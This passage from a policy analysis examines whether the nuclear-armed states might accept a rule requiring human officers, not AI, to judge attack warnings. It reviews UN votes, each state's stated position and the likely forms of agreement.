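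The three governments split over a separate resolution on military AI in general. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it and five other states abstained, but Britain and France did neither. A general refusal to discuss military AI at the United Nations therefore cannot explain why Britain and France opposed the nuclear text. They may have objected to its treatment of nuclear disarmament, which the Assembly calls the only absolute guarantee against nuclear use, or to other countries making demands about their command systems. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, lists the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states, rivalry and uneven commitments as limits on what the nuclear resolution can achieve.

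These votes are weak evidence of how each state would respond to the ban itself, because a government might reject a rule from the General Assembly and still adopt it as its own policy.

### The autumn 2026 session

The disarmament committee was due to take up AI in nuclear command again in autumn 2026, and India's October statement shows that delegations discussed it. It is unclear whether the committee voted on a successor to resolution 80/23.

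Relations among the nuclear powers were poor by then. The NPT review conference had ended in May without consensus. In October the committee adopted a Japanese-led resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons with 150 votes in favour, but China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

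At a later conference on the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, 75 states urged nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned of the risks of AI in nuclear command, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026), a Telugu-language report from December. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away. Supporters of a ban on AI as the sole judge of a warning could probably find a majority for it at the United Nations, but they would still lack the support of the countries that operate the warning systems.

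### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and said the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control", "forms and degree of human involvement" and similar phrases into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. It objected to "predictability", "reliability" and "explainability" for the same reason.

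A requirement for human control is open to some objection, because states could disagree about whether an officer who approves a machine's count of incoming missiles in ten seconds has exercised it. A clause requiring a named officer to make every attack assessment would avoid most of the disputed wording. It would also give Russian negotiators a definite rule to accept or refuse.

Russia might not accept the ban even if the wording were clearer. It listed several ways of exercising human control, which suggests that it wants each state to choose its own, whereas the ban would prescribe one. The ban might also require Russia to change its warning procedure.

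Russia is willing to pursue rules on other technology through the United Nations. In the autumn 2026 debate on cybersecurity, it proposed a resolution favouring a legally binding treaty, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. In November, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, despite American and European Union objections reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russia had left military uses out of that draft. North Korea co-sponsored it, according to *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site CNews. Both countries appear comfortable with international texts on AI that do not cover their armed forces.

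### American resistance to global governance

The United States objects mainly to the United Nations as the forum. It voted no in 2025, although it had supported a similar resolution on military AI in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It called an attempt to determine AI's future at the United Nations "a gross violation of national sovereignty" and feared a global regime with control over American forces.

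That explanation concerned the general resolution on military AI, but its reasoning would apply even more strongly to a UN rule on how NORAD assesses an attack. The United States has kept to this position. In September 2026 it told the Security Council that it opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews. In October the United States told the disarmament committee that the United Nations was the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence" in the military domain.

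The same explanation leaves two other routes open. The delegation welcomed engagement with other nations in settings outside the United Nations, which would allow an agreement with China or a joint statement with allies. It also praised the Pentagon for issuing the first military policy on autonomy in weapons. An administration that takes pride in its national rules might add one on attack warning, particularly if it could present the rule as an American standard for others to follow.

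Some technical discussion may be possible even within the UN system. Governments and civil society groups met informally in Geneva in June 2026 for the first UN exchange on military AI (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). The UN Institute for Disarmament Research has also opened a centre on AI and security, with money from all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, named early warning as one of the areas AI is entering and said it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026).

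Geiss was vague about what the institute's new forum on military AI would do. To help answer the question he raised, it could ask former warning officers and engineers what a person must see and do before an assessment counts as human. Governments that would vote against a resolution might still send experts to such a meeting, since attending would not commit them to anything.

### China's changing interest

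China's interest in the ban depends partly on how fast its warning system improves. With only the ground-based sensors China had in 2021, its leaders would probably have too little warning to count on launching before incoming missiles landed. Requiring a human assessment would put them at little disadvantage, because they would be waiting for the attack to arrive anyway.

Satellites could give China much more warning of an attack. Launch on warning would then become a realistic option, which would make a false alarm much more dangerous. A human check would be more valuable, but the delay it caused would also matter more.

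China might favour the check because it has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. If it launched because of a false alarm, it would break that promise without meaning to. India has the same policy, and a human assessor would help both countries keep to it.

The growth of China's arsenal also gives China a stake in how American officers judge attack warnings. The American delegation told the disarmament committee that China was engaged in the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War. When China had few missiles that could reach the United States, American officers had good reason to dismiss a report of several hundred. As the arsenal grows, such a report becomes more believable, so a wrong count is harder to spot. China would therefore benefit from an American rule requiring people to check the size of an attack as well as its existence. The United States would benefit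 from a similar Chinese rule for the same reason.

China could build the check into a new warning system more cheaply than Russia or the United States could add it to an old one, because engineers could include a separate channel for sensor data from the start. But a military with little experience of false alarms may be tempted to rely on software, since fewer of its officers have learned to doubt the warnings they see.

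### The American-Chinese dialogue

The most obvious place to raise a shared rule is the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. ABC News describes a proposal for an alert system covering AI safety problems that could threaten national security. It is unclear whether the two governments intend to discuss nuclear warning.

The major nuclear-armed states had done little groundwork for such a ban by mid-2026. In 2021 the U.S. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that the United States discuss AI's effect on crisis stability with China and Russia. Yet in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions between the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

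The simplest step would be to extend the Biden-Xi statement, which covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, to judgments about whether an attack is under way and how large it is. Neither government would have to reveal how its software works. China might hesitate because a promise about warning would draw attention to a system it prefers to keep secret, and the Trump administration might not want to build on a Biden agreement. But Trump's officials have already repeated a Biden-era pledge that covers "informing" nuclear decisions, so the idea would not be new to them.

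An alert system could also help after a false alarm. If American software reported Chinese missiles and officers found the error, Washington could explain why its aircraft had taken off. Chinese officers might be more likely to believe the explanation if both governments had already agreed that people must judge every warning. But both governments would be reluctant to admit such a failure, and a reassuring message during a crisis could look like deception.

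### Who could accept which form

A government could make a unilateral statement about its own forces. Two or more governments could make parallel statements adopting the same rule without signing an agreement, or they could negotiate a binding text. The table lists the states from most to least likely to accept a rule that names attack assessment.

| State | Unilateral statement | Parallel statements | Binding text |
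|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Britain | Likely, if the United States does not object | Likely, with France and the United States | Only with the other major nuclear powers |
| 2. France | Possible | Likely, with Britain and the United States | Only with the other major nuclear powers |
| 3. United States | Possible, as an interpretation of its 2026 pledge | Possible, with allies or China | Very unlikely through the United Nations |
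| 4. Pakistan | Possible | Possible, with India | Only if India accepted the same duty |
| 5. India | Possible | Possible, with Pakistan or China | Only in a universal and non-discriminatory treaty |
| 6. China | Unlikely | Possible, with the United States | Unlikely |
| 7. Russia | Unlikely beyond its general wording | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 8. Israel | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
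| 9. North Korea | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

Britain and France are the most likely to accept the rule because they would give up the least. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and France most of them, so neither needs to launch before an attack lands. Britain has also urged other nuclear states to make commitments on human control. But it probably relies on American satellites for much of its warning, so it might be able to promise only that a British officer would judge what the Americans sent.

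The United States is slightly less likely to accept a ban, but its acceptance would matter far more because it has a large warning system, the option of launching on warning, and companies eager to automate parts of the work. Its commanders have already promised that AI will stay subordinate to people. The easiest step would be for the Pentagon to state that "informing" a presidential decision includes assessing an attack and its size. This would require no vote in Congress or at the United Nations, but a later administration could withdraw the statement just as easily.

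Pakistan ranks just above India because it has endorsed wording that covers how decisions are informed, though India's military posture fits the rule better. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and since 1998 it has sponsored a UN resolution that warns about weapons on hair-trigger alert. Each country would probably be reluctant to describe its warning procedures unless the other did too. Missiles would take only minutes to fly between them, so both might doubt that a careful assessment was possible, but the short flight time is also a strong reason not to launch on a warning at all.

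China is more likely to make a statement in parallel with the United States than to act alone, because it would receive a promise in return and be treated as an equal. It made one such statement in November 2024. Russia might follow an American-Chinese statement to avoid being isolated, but it would probably keep its own wording about human judgment and avoid specifying what a warning officer must do.

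India is the most open in principle to a binding agreement. It has offered to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal commitment, but insists on a universal, non-discriminatory framework for disarmament. A treaty on those terms would have to include Israel and North Korea, the two states least likely to join. A smaller agreement between the United States and China would be more realistic, but both would have to accept that they could not verify what happened inside each other's warning centres.
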